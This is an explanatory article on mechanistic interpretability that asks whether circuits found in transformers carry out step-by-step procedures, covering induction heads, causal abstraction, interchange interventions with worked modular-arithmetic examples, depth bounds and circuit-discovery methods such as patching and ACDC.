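# Do circuits found in neural networks carry out step-by-step procedures?

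## Circuits, procedures and ordered stages

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and how it is trained, but training sets the weights, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the method those weights carry out. Researchers try to recover that method. They commonly isolate a small part of the network, called a circuit, and describe what it does as a procedure in which each step uses the result of the one before. For example, a language model asked for the capital of the country that sushi comes from might first retrieve Japan and then Tokyo.

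The model might also have stored the whole answer during training, or run several rough rules in parallel whose contributions add up to Tokyo. We can't tell which happened from the output, which is the same in each case, or from a list of the parts involved.

### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies one position. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the position's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum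 of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

A standard layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. From the stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and those to its left, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of the values to the stream at the querying position. Queries and keys decide where information comes from; values decide what information moves. The heads of one layer run in parallel, so none of them can use another's result. The layer's second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, the feed-forward part), then transforms the stream at each position separately and adds its output too. For layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step, this gives

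$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* is the residual stream. After the last layer the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so what the first layer wrote remains available to the last unless some component cancels it. This matters for any step-by-step account because a late component can draw on the original token directly, and an early result can reach the output without passing through the stage that is supposed to use it. Skipping a stage in this way is called a bypass.

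### What a circuit is

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, or finer units within them, and the edges are the connections along which information passes. Here, a circuit means a subset of a network's components and the connections between them that is claimed to account for one behaviour. Some researchers look for a circuit that serves a whole task, represented by a dataset of prompts, while others trace the computation behind the response to a single prompt. A procedure is meant to work on inputs nobody has tried yet, so a circuit traced on one prompt is weak evidence that the network carries out a procedure.

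A circuit, as described so far, shows only how parts of a network are connected. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether circuit explanations are unique, identifies two assumptions the field makes: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse part of the network executes that algorithm. Finding a small subnetwork that reproduces the behaviour supports part of the second assumption, but doesn't show which algorithm the subnetwork executes or whether that algorithm has stages.

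### What makes a procedure sequential

A sequential procedure is a set of operations, called stages, in which at least one stage needs the output of another. Each stage has stated inputs and a stated output. An output that a later stage needs is called an intermediate value. A candidate procedure is the written-out sequence of stages that someone claims a circuit carries out.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One operation, B₁, outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Another, B₂, does the same for the last two. A final operation, C, outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, B₁ gives 1, B₂ gives 0, and C gives 0. Geiger and colleagues treat this as a causal model, consisting of variables, a rule that fixes each variable from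 others, and arrows that show which depends on which. Forcing B₂ to 1 cuts its dependence on the last two inputs and changes C to 1.

The steps in this procedure are ordered only by dependence. C depends on both B₁ and B₂, but they don't depend on each other, so the procedure puts neither first, and a machine can compute them in either order or at the same time. A table with sixteen entries, one for each input, would also return the right C every time without computing or storing B₁ or B₂.

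A claim that a network carries out a procedure must therefore cover the individual stages. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require each step of the recovered algorithm to stay close to what the corresponding part of the network computes, in addition to matching input-output behavior. They add that even when each step matches well in isolation, the chained steps can diverge from the network because small errors compound.

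### Three places where order can lie

Within one pass through the network, steps can be ordered by layer. A head in layer 5 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote, but not the other way around. If each attention operation depends on the one before, a single pass can therefore contain at most as many of them as the network has layers.

A computation can also be ordered across token positions. When a transformer reads a prompt, it processes all the positions in a layer at once, so the left-to-right order of the text is not the order in which it processes them. The text order does limit how information flows, because in text-generating models a position can use information only from itself and positions to its left. For example, a network could combine the words of a person's name at the name's last token, then use the result at the end of the sentence.

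Finally, the ordered stages can be steps that the model generates one after another. The model runs once for every token it produces and appends each token to the input of the next run, so a later run can use a result written out in an earlier one. Some models feed back an internal vector instead of a token, which produces hidden steps. Everyday talk of a model's "steps" fits this case best, but circuit methods are least useful here. Barez and colleagues note that most of these methods explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to trace. Even when steps are generated in order, this is weak evidence that a later step depends on an earlier one, because a later run can also attend to the original question and may get its answer from that alone.

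### Layer order belongs to the architecture

Every transformer runs its layers in sequence, whatever it is computing, so heads in earlier layers always act before heads in later ones, even if the heads are unrelated. Layer order therefore cannot confirm that a circuit carries out a proposed procedure, though it can rule one out, because a stage cannot use a result that only a deeper layer produces in the same pass.

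Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the general point that without some interpretation of what the vectors stand for, the only "algorithm" one can name in a trained network is the forward pass itself, which is a trivial answer. They also describe an influential argument that does not address this problem. Researchers measured how well they could read different linguistic properties from each layer of BERT, an early language model, and found surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. They concluded that BERT processes language in the same order as a classical software pipeline. But such measurements cannot show whether a property that becomes readable in a later layer was computed from one that became readable earlier.

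It is also easy to mistake an ordered list of a circuit's components for a procedure. *Algorithmic Mode*, a web guide to what different interpretability claims require, illustrates this with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Saying that duplicate-token heads fire, then inhibition heads, then name-mover heads only lists the components by depth. The description becomes a procedure once it makes claims about what the heads do, each of which could be false: the duplicate-token heads write a signal marking the repeated name, the inhibition heads read that signal and suppress the name, and the name-mover heads copy the name that is left.

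In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that networks with the same architecture can learn different strategies. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. The networks learned one of four strategies, depending on how many different chains the training data contained and how long training lasted. In one strategy, the first attention layer pools almost evenly over the whole sequence and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies directly into a prediction, so the current state plays essentially no role. In another, the first layer attends to the previous state, and the second layer uses this to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The other two identify which training chain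 produced the sequence and recall its transition probabilities. Layer one ran before layer two in every network, but only some networks had a second attention stage that depended on the first.

### The induction head

The simplest two-stage circuit in the literature predicts the next token by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and called the second of its heads an induction head. Given a text of the form "A B … A", the circuit raises the probability that B comes next. For example, if a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text now breaks off after a second "D", "urs", the circuit makes "ley" more likely.

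In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies over information about the token there. The stream at "ley" then holds both the token "ley" and the information that "urs" came before it.

In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the final "urs", and compares it with keys built from the marks. The best match is at "ley", so the head attends there and copies "ley", which raises its score as the next token.

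The second stage needs the first to record, at each token's position, which token came before it. Without this record, a query for "urs" would match the earlier "urs" itself, one place too far to the left. The first stage doesn't need to supply the copied token, "ley", because it was in the stream from the start. The second stage's dependence on the first also explains why Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in one-layer models, where no head can use another's output.

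Elhage and colleagues tested the account on repeated blocks of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. That counts against a stored table of common word pairs, but it doesn't completely establish the mechanism, because they mention that some models have a second algorithm for the same behaviour that uses position information. The distinction between behaviour and mechanism matters more in larger models. Because the weights of those models are much harder to analyse, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head in them by its copying behaviour on repeated random sequences. Calling a head in a large model an induction head is therefore no evidence that it carries out the two stages, and Olsson and colleagues rate much of their own evidence about large models as correlational.

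The textbook account of induction heads is incomplete even in a small model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested it on a two-layer attention-only model by replacing every input that the account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, this would barely hurt the model's predictions. As a baseline, feeding the induction heads entirely from the other text raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from 0.160 to 0.213. Taking the values only from the raw tokens closed 90% of that gap, taking the keys only from the previous-token head closed 79%, and taking the queries only from the raw tokens closed 51%. All three restrictions together closed 35%.

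A refined account closed 86% of the gap. It let the matching draw on the last three tokens instead of one, and it included other first-layer heads, several of which attend to copies of the current token. These figures come from one small model, on tokens chosen because induction helps with them. Still, they show clearly where the simple two-stage description falls short. The later heads do depend on the earlier layer, as that description holds, but they take more from it than a single mark, and the description leaves most of the effect unexplained.

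### Levels of description and kinds of claim

Interpretability researchers often borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for studying an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and operations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that realise them. Palumbo and colleagues trained a network that illustrates these levels. At the computational level, the network solves 2-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions of the form "this or that" can all be true together. At the algorithmic level, according to their analysis, it first parses the formula into its clauses and then in effect tries the possible assignments of true and false, which is feasible with five variables. Efficient methods for 2-SAT exist, and the problem would be the same if the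 network used one of them. The heads and MLPs that do the parsing and the trying belong to the implementation level.

Step-by-step claims belong to the algorithmic level, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes as a matter of the series of computations that achieves the system's function. Circuits are harder to place. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, file them under implementation, with induction heads as their example, whereas *Algorithmic Mode* presents induction heads as a model algorithmic claim. The disagreement mostly dissolves once one separates the two heads and their connection, which are implementation, from "mark each token with its predecessor, match, copy", which is an algorithm. Trouble starts when evidence for the heads passes as evidence for the algorithm. (Philosophers have a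 more radical worry, that a loose enough mapping lets almost any system count as implementing almost any algorithm.)

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar distinction in the field's history. Researchers first asked whether a network encodes some property, then whether a component causes a behaviour, and then which algorithm connects input to output. Answering these questions for the induction head means making three increasingly strong claims.

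The weakest claim is that the stream at "ley" contains the information that the preceding token was "urs". One can recover this information with, for instance, a probe, which is a simple model trained for the purpose. The information could be present without affecting anything.

The claim that the mark affects the output is a causal claim. If disabling the previous-token head makes the model less likely to predict "ley", then the head matters, but its output might feed the final scores directly or be used by some third component.

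The procedural claim is more specific than the others and makes a prediction they do not. If the induction head uses the mark to determine where to attend, then moving the mark should change what the head copies. For example, if we erase "preceded by urs" at "ley" and write it at an unrelated word earlier in the story, the model should now favour that word as the continuation. Interchange interventions test such predictions systematically by setting an intermediate value to what it would be on a different input.

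## Writing down the procedure and its rivals

Unlike the account of the induction head, many descriptions of circuits make no prediction that could turn out false. For example, the description "The early layers process the numbers and the later layers combine them into an answer" fits almost any network that can do arithmetic, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would count against it.

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, object that much circuit research is exploratory and starts without a clear hypothesis. They propose starting with algorithms that could solve the task, then looking for each one in the network. Known algorithms for finding a route through a graph include breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm.

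### The procedure as a causal model

A small arithmetic task makes a convenient example. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used it to study a transformer with hidden thought steps. The input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the task is to update a running value *s* once for each number after the first:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

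"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. On the input (3, 4, 5), s₂ is 3·4 + 1 = 13. The next update gives 13·5 + 1 = 66, and 66 mod 50 is 16, which is the answer.

As a causal model, this procedure has the variables x₁, x₂, x₃, s₂ and s₃, and the two updates are its operations. Arrows run from x₁ and x₂ to s₂, and from s₂ and x₃ to s₃. No arrow runs from x₁ to s₃, so the first number can affect the answer only through s₂.

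*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even a modest claim such as "this circuit computes that function" is about causal influence inside the network, and that it stays ambiguous until someone states the variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues had already built a method on this idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They write the hypothesis as a causal model, search the network for places that might hold its variables, and swap values at those places to see whether the network's output changes in the same way as the causal model's.

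### Four requirements

*Algorithmic Mode* is part of Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits. The framework is unsigned and so carries little authority, but its conditions for calling something an algorithm largely agree with what named researchers recommend. They require a candidate procedure to specify what each stage does, give each dependence a direction, put the stages in an order that an experiment could contradict, and account for the behaviour with those stages alone.

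A description specifies an operation if a reader could program it. "Updates the running value" is too vague, but "multiplies the running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder mod 50" is specific enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show why this matters by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. Silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover, so the immediate disruption reflects a shock to other circuits as well as the region's own function. Disabling part of a network can mislead researchers in the same way. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the operation first, then deriving from it which later quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. In the arithmetic example, raising s₂ from 13 to 15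 should raise the answer by 2·5 = 10 and leave the network's record of x₃ unchanged.

The written procedure has to give the direction of each dependence, because correlation alone doesn't show it. In any network that solves the task, s₂ and the answer vary together, whether or not the network computes s₂. The arrow from s₂ to s₃ means that changing s₂ changes the answer, while changing x₃ changes the answer but not s₂. The absence of an arrow from x₁ to s₃ is just as important, because it means x₁ affects the answer only through s₂. If we hold s₂ at 13 and replace x₁, the answer should stay at 16. If it changes, the network has a path from x₁ to the answer that bypasses s₂.

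A single intervention often can't settle such questions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement, in which both hemispheres of the motor cortex showed preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either hemisphere could evidently maintain the activity and restore it in the other, so silencing only one would have made that hemisphere look unnecessary.

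We can test the order of stages once the procedure specifies the layer, token position or generated step at which each value is available. Changing s₂ should alter the answer if done before the next stage reads s₂, but not afterwards. Without such a prediction, the words "first" and "then" only restate the order of the layers.

Finally, the stages must be sufficient. Someone who follows the written procedure by hand should get the network's answers, and the components assigned to the stages should be able to produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. The causal scrubbing test showed that the simple account of induction heads fell short of this requirement.

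### Predicting the answer before the experiment

With the procedure written down, we can predict the result of an interchange intervention exactly. Suppose the base input is (3, 4, 5), which gives s₂ = 13 and the answer 16, and the source input is (2, 7, 9), which gives s₂ = 2·7 + 1 = 15 and the answer 36. We run the network on the base input, but replace the activation at the place that supposedly holds s₂ with the one from the source run. If the next stage uses that value, it should combine the source's 15 with the base's 5 to get 15·5 + 1 = 76, and the network should answer 26 after subtracting 50.

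This answer is correct for neither input, which is what makes it informative. Other contents at the same site would lead to other answers:

| What the patch brings from the source run | Answer |
|---|---|
| The intermediate value s₂ | 15·5 + 1 → 26 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 16 |
| The finished answer | 36 |
| Only the last input, x₃ | 13·9 + 1 → 18 |
| Only the first input, x₁ | (2·4 + 1)·5 + 1 → 46 |
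| Only the second input, x₂ | (3·7 + 1)·5 + 1 → 11 |

An answer of 16 means the network did not use the patched site. The network might still have s₂ somewhere else or in several copies. An answer of 36 means the patch carried the source's answer, perhaps because the site is too late in the network or the patch covers too much of it.

Even 26 leaves some doubt, because the site might hold both raw inputs, 2 and 7, with a later component multiplying them. Comparing the site's activations for inputs that share an intermediate value, such as those beginning (2, 7) and (1, 14), would help. If the site holds only s₂, the activations should be nearly the same.

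One correct prediction could also be luck. Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and the procedure agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. They should fix their predictions beforehand, because it is easy to explain any result after seeing it. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud recommends that researchers derive a falsifiable prediction from the proposed mechanism and register it before they generate the test data.

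### Inputs that keep the answers apart

Carelessly chosen inputs can make a useless test look like a success. Liang and Pan prove that if *d* is the largest factor that the last input shares with 50, then exactly *d* different running values lead to each possible answer. The last input in the base run is 5, so five values of s₂ (3, 13, 23, 33 and 43) lead to 16.

Suppose we had picked (2, 11, 9) as the source, with an s₂ of 23. The procedure would predict 16 after the swap, but so would the hypothesis that the network ignores the site. This will happen often with random inputs, since 29 of the 49 nonzero inputs share a factor with 50.

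Trouble also arises when the source ends in the same number as the base. The source (2, 7, 5) has 26 as its own answer, so an answer of 26 after the swap could mean that the network used s₂ or that the patch simply carried the answer over. Using a different last number usually helps, but not always: (2, 7, 15) gives 26 too. With primes marking the source's values, a pair of inputs separates the three main outcomes if

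$$(s_2' - s_2)\,x_3 \not\equiv 0, \qquad s_2'\,(x_3' - x_3) \not\equiv 0, \qquad s_2 x_3 \not\equiv s_2' x_3' \pmod{50}$$

The first condition ensures that the predicted answer differs from the base's answer, the second that it differs from the source's answer, and the third that the base's answer differs from the source's.

The same problem arises in the simplest example in the literature, a network that adds three digits, which Geiger and colleagues use to introduce their method. The network supposedly sums the first two digits and then adds the third. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping the intermediate sum should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But if the network summed the last two digits first, swapping that sum would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Geiger and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring agreement on every pair of inputs. Anyone who tests only a sample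 has to include pairs that distinguish the possible procedures. With the same base, for example, a source of (4, 7, 9) would give 14 if the network summed the first two digits first and 17 if it summed the last two first.

### The rivals

Choosing such inputs requires knowing the rival accounts. The arithmetic task has at least four, each describing a different mechanism that would produce the same outputs on normal inputs.

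The crudest rival is a lookup table with an entry for every input. It needs 50³ = 125,000 entries for three numbers and 6.25 million for four, so it soon becomes implausible if the network also succeeds on inputs missing from its training data. But a network that memorises can still follow the staged procedure. It could memorise the 2,500 combinations of a running value and a next input, then use that table twice, where the second lookup uses the result of the first.

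A network might instead apply several unordered rules, each of which narrows down the answer without using another's result. On (3, 4, 5), one rule could use the fact that x₃ is a multiple of 5 to limit the answer to numbers ending in 1 or 6. Another could use the fact that x₂ is even and x₃ is odd, which makes the answer even. Together they leave 6, 16, 26, 36 and 46. A further rule based on the last digits of x₁ and x₂ could favour 16, and the network would produce the answer without any component holding 13.

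Algebra supplies a shortcut formula. Substituting the first update into the next gives

$$s_3 = x_1x_2x_3 + x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

and Liang and Pan give the general version for any number of steps. How much this differs from the staged procedure depends on how the network groups the product. If it multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, it holds 12 where the staged procedure has 13, and swapping in the source's 14 again leads to 26. Only the place where the network adds 1 has moved. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, nothing in it corresponds to s₂, and swapping that product gives 3·63 + 5 + 1 = 195, or 45.

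The most instructive rival is a parallel scan, which combines steps before the value they will act on has been computed. Updating with the input 4 means "multiply by 4 and add 1", and updating with 5 means "multiply by 5 and add 1". Updating with 4 and then 5 therefore means "multiply by 20 and add 6". In general, "multiply by *a* and add *b*" followed by "multiply by *c* and add *d*" becomes "multiply by *ac* and add *bc* + *d*".

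The longer input (3, 4, 5, 2, 7) has four updates. In the first round, a scan combines the updates for 4 and 5 into "multiply by 20 and add 6" and, at the same time, those for 2 and 7 into "multiply by 14 and add 8". In the second round, it combines these two results into "multiply by 30 and add 42", after removing multiples of 50. Applying this to 3 gives 132, which reduces to 32. Working one step at a time also gives 32, but goes through 13, 16 and 33, which the scan never computes.

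Each round halves the number of pieces left, so *n* steps need about log₂(*n*) rounds. That means three rounds for 8 steps and seven for 100. A scan also has stages, since its second round depends on its first, but they differ from the stages of the step-by-step procedure.

### Shortcuts in shallow networks

Transformers suit this kind of parallel work well. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied semiautomata, which are machines with a fixed set of states in which the current state and the next input symbol determine the next state. The arithmetic task is a semiautomaton with 50 states. A network can imitate such a machine by performing one transition per layer, but then it needs as many layers as there are steps. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps.

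They prove that depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps is always enough for a transformer, using the same idea as the scan. The width needed grows at most with the square of the number of states. For a large class of machines, called solvable, they prove that a fixed depth is enough however long the input gets, but the width can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states. The remaining machines include one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. If two classes of parallel computation are different, as theorists believe, no fixed depth is enough for these machines when width grows only polynomially and numerical precision only logarithmically with the input's length.

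These theorems show what a transformer could do, but training might produce something else. Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 steps. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks could not have done this by memorising whole sequences, because they saw at most a million of them, a tiny fraction of those possible.

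For parity, the network's errors suggest which method it uses. A parity machine has two states and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. A shortcut is to count all the 1s with attention and use the MLP to compute whether the total is odd or even. The MLP must learn the right output for each total, so it should fail on totals that were rare in training. Accuracy did fall when Liu and colleagues changed how often 1s appeared, and it depended on the number of 1s in the sequence. Recurrent networks, which update a state at every step, stayed at 100%. This is good evidence for counting, though it comes from the network's outputs alone. For most of the machines, however, Liu and colleagues do not claim to know which shortcut the network learned. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) later reported scan-like mechanisms in language models trained to track permutations.

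A transformer can also follow a long chain of lookups in fewer layers than there are lookups. In such a chain, each fact leads to the next, as sushi leads to Japan and Japan to Tokyo. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, constructed a transformer of constant width that follows *k* lookups with ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Sixteen lookups therefore take six layers. They also show that depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k*, given limits on the network's size and an unproven conjecture about parallel computation.

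Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, derive bounds for a given number of layers. With *L* attention layers, the largest number of lookup steps *S* that a single pass can complete satisfies

$$2^{L-1} - 1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1} - 1}{2}$$

That is 3 to 4 steps for three layers, 7 to 13 for four, and 15 to 40 for five. In their model, the first layer joins the two halves of each fact. In every later layer, a position can absorb the contents of any earlier position that shares a symbol with it. Joining two neighbouring stretches of the chain doubles the length of the stretch a position holds. A position that holds the middle stretch can triple the length by joining a stretch at each end, but only if both stretches come earlier in the text, so the exact limit depends on the order of the facts.

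The bounds rest on the idealised assumptions that matching always works, that every position has room to keep everything it has absorbed, and that the task consists only of lookups without loops. They don't carry over directly to arithmetic, where combining two steps takes a calculation. Still, a trained three-layer model behaved roughly in line with the bounds. It solved three-step problems perfectly. On four-step problems, its accuracy was about 90% when the third fact came after the second and fourth, and only about 20% otherwise. On five-step problems, its overall accuracy fell to 25.1%.

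### What depth can rule out

Counting the layers in these networks is a way to test whether they perform one step per layer, without any experiment inside them. Tian and colleagues' three-layer model needs its first layer to join the halves of each fact, which leaves two layers for lookups. At one link per layer it could solve only two steps, but it solves three. Liu and colleagues' networks are a more extreme case, since 16 layers cannot perform 100 transitions at one per layer.

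Counting layers rules out the account in which each layer carries out one transition, but not every step-by-step account. Ten layers could carry out a hundred transitions if each did ten in a row and passed on the resulting state. But unless the network exploits some structure in the machine, each layer must distinguish every possible run of ten symbols. There are 1,024 such runs with a two-symbol alphabet and ten billion with a ten-symbol one, so this account is feasible for parity but infeasible for larger alphabets.

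The count also has to include every pass, because a model that writes out its intermediate results, or feeds hidden vectors back into itself, goes through all its layers again each time. When Liu and colleagues had transformers write out the running state and biased their attention toward recent tokens, the models learned the step-by-step solution and continued to work on longer sequences.

Depth is least helpful for telling step-by-step updating from a scan when the problem is short and the model is deep. Applying three updates one at a time takes three layers, while a scan takes two rounds, and a language model with dozens of layers has room for either.

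## Finding the circuit and checking that it accounts for the behaviour

Counting layers cannot rule out most candidate procedures, so the next step is to find the part of the network that produces the behaviour. Researchers do this mainly by changing what one component passes on and measuring how the output shifts. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most such studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that bring it out and a score that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then remove components and connections for as long as the behaviour persists. They work out what the remaining parts compute only after this removal.

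### Prompts, partners and units

The best-known example is the GPT-2 small circuit from the first section, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the repeated one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

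Each prompt also needs a partner that lacks whatever the behaviour depends on. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but put in three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The search misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, so the choice of partner limits what it can find. Here the two prompts share their grammar, so the search won't find heads that predict that a name comes next, and the circuit can explain only why the network gives Mary a higher probability than John.

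The units can be layers, attention heads, neurons, or learned features, which are directions in a layer's activations that each seem to represent one thing. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but about 32,000 connections in the graph that Conmy and colleagues used. Searching over heads takes little compute, but keeping a head means keeping all its connections to later components. Searching over connections can keep some of these and remove others, but it requires many more tests.

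### Patching

In activation patching, researchers run the network on the original prompt and on its partner, and store the activations. They then run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one from the partner run. If the logit difference falls, the component mattered. This is the same operation as an interchange intervention, except that researchers don't predict which answer should come out.

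Researchers can also do the swap in reverse, putting an original activation into the partner run to see whether it brings the behaviour back. The two directions can give different results. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, but restoring just one brings it back.

A drop in the score doesn't show which later component used the patched activation. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes only the signal a head sends to one chosen receiver. In their version, that signal may pass through MLPs on the way but not through other heads.

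### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small finds all the names in the sentence, removes the repeated one and outputs the name that is left. Their circuit for this has 26 attention heads in 7 classes, which is 18% of the model's 144 heads. They give its size as 1.1% of the network because they count each head separately at every token position.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the final scores and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that favour the right name. These name-mover heads give that name 59% of their attention on average, and they copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name through such a head's weights, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

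Next, Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads attend. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that mattered, called inhibition heads. When they replaced the messages from these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads attend to the second "John", and they could be passing on either the name ("avoid John") or a position ("avoid the fourth word"). Tests on prompts where the two signals disagree showed that both matter, but position matters more.

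The inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from elsewhere. Patching the paths into their values identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend back to the first "John", and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after it and rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers. Changing only the position information in these heads' output lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

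This is the best evidence for the staged account, because it shows what passes between two stages, not just that something does. The evidence for other links is weaker. Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to see how duplicate-token heads record a position, or how induction heads, which normally copy tokens, signal a position instead. They also did not analyse the MLPs. The network can still do the task when any one MLP after the first layer's is disabled, but it fails when all of those later MLPs are disabled together. Since path patching lets signals pass through MLPs, one of them could be doing part of a stage without being detected.

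### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues traced this circuit by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the pruning with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts at the output and goes through the incoming connections one at a time, replacing each one's signal with the signal from the partner prompt. If the network's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. It then does the same for the components that still feed into the output, and so on back to the input. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small gives more probability to end years later than 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

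ACDC needs at least one run for every connection it tries. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used about 736 GPU-hours to extract circuits from five models, the largest with only 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC's result also depends on the threshold, the score and sometimes the order in which it tries the connections. It also tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. Two heads in the indirect-object circuit lower the score of the right name, which perhaps limits the penalty for confident mistakes. ACDC never found these heads when it scored by logit difference, and found them with the other score only at very small thresholds.

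Attribution patching avoids the many runs by estimating each effect from a slope. If *a* is a component's activation on the original prompt, *a′* its activation on the partner and *m* the score, then

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so the compute needed barely grows with the number of connections. But the estimate can be wrong when the score doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the score equals the activation *a* up to 1 and then stays at 1, and *a* is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the partner. Patching would lower the score from 1 to 0, but the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

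The integrated-gradients version averages the slope over several points between the two activations. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of −1. Five points are a common choice, which takes several times as much computation as the plain version but still far less than patching every connection separately. Like patching one connection at a time, this method does not measure the combined effect of patching several connections. Some methods therefore learn a mask over all connections at once, training it to preserve the output while switching off as many connections as possible, but this takes a lot of memory in large models.

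Attribution graphs use learned features as their units, which are often easier to interpret than attention heads because one head can have several functions. Researchers build a replacement model by swapping each MLP for a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few active features at a time. For one prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values and add error terms to make up the difference between each transcoder's output and the MLP's. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a product that they can calculate exactly, and they draw these influences as a graph.

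Most of the work is in training the transcoders. The graph describes the replacement model on a single prompt, so researchers have to confirm its links by intervening in the original network. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why a head attended where it did. That would hide the main link in the indirect-object circuit, because the inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend.

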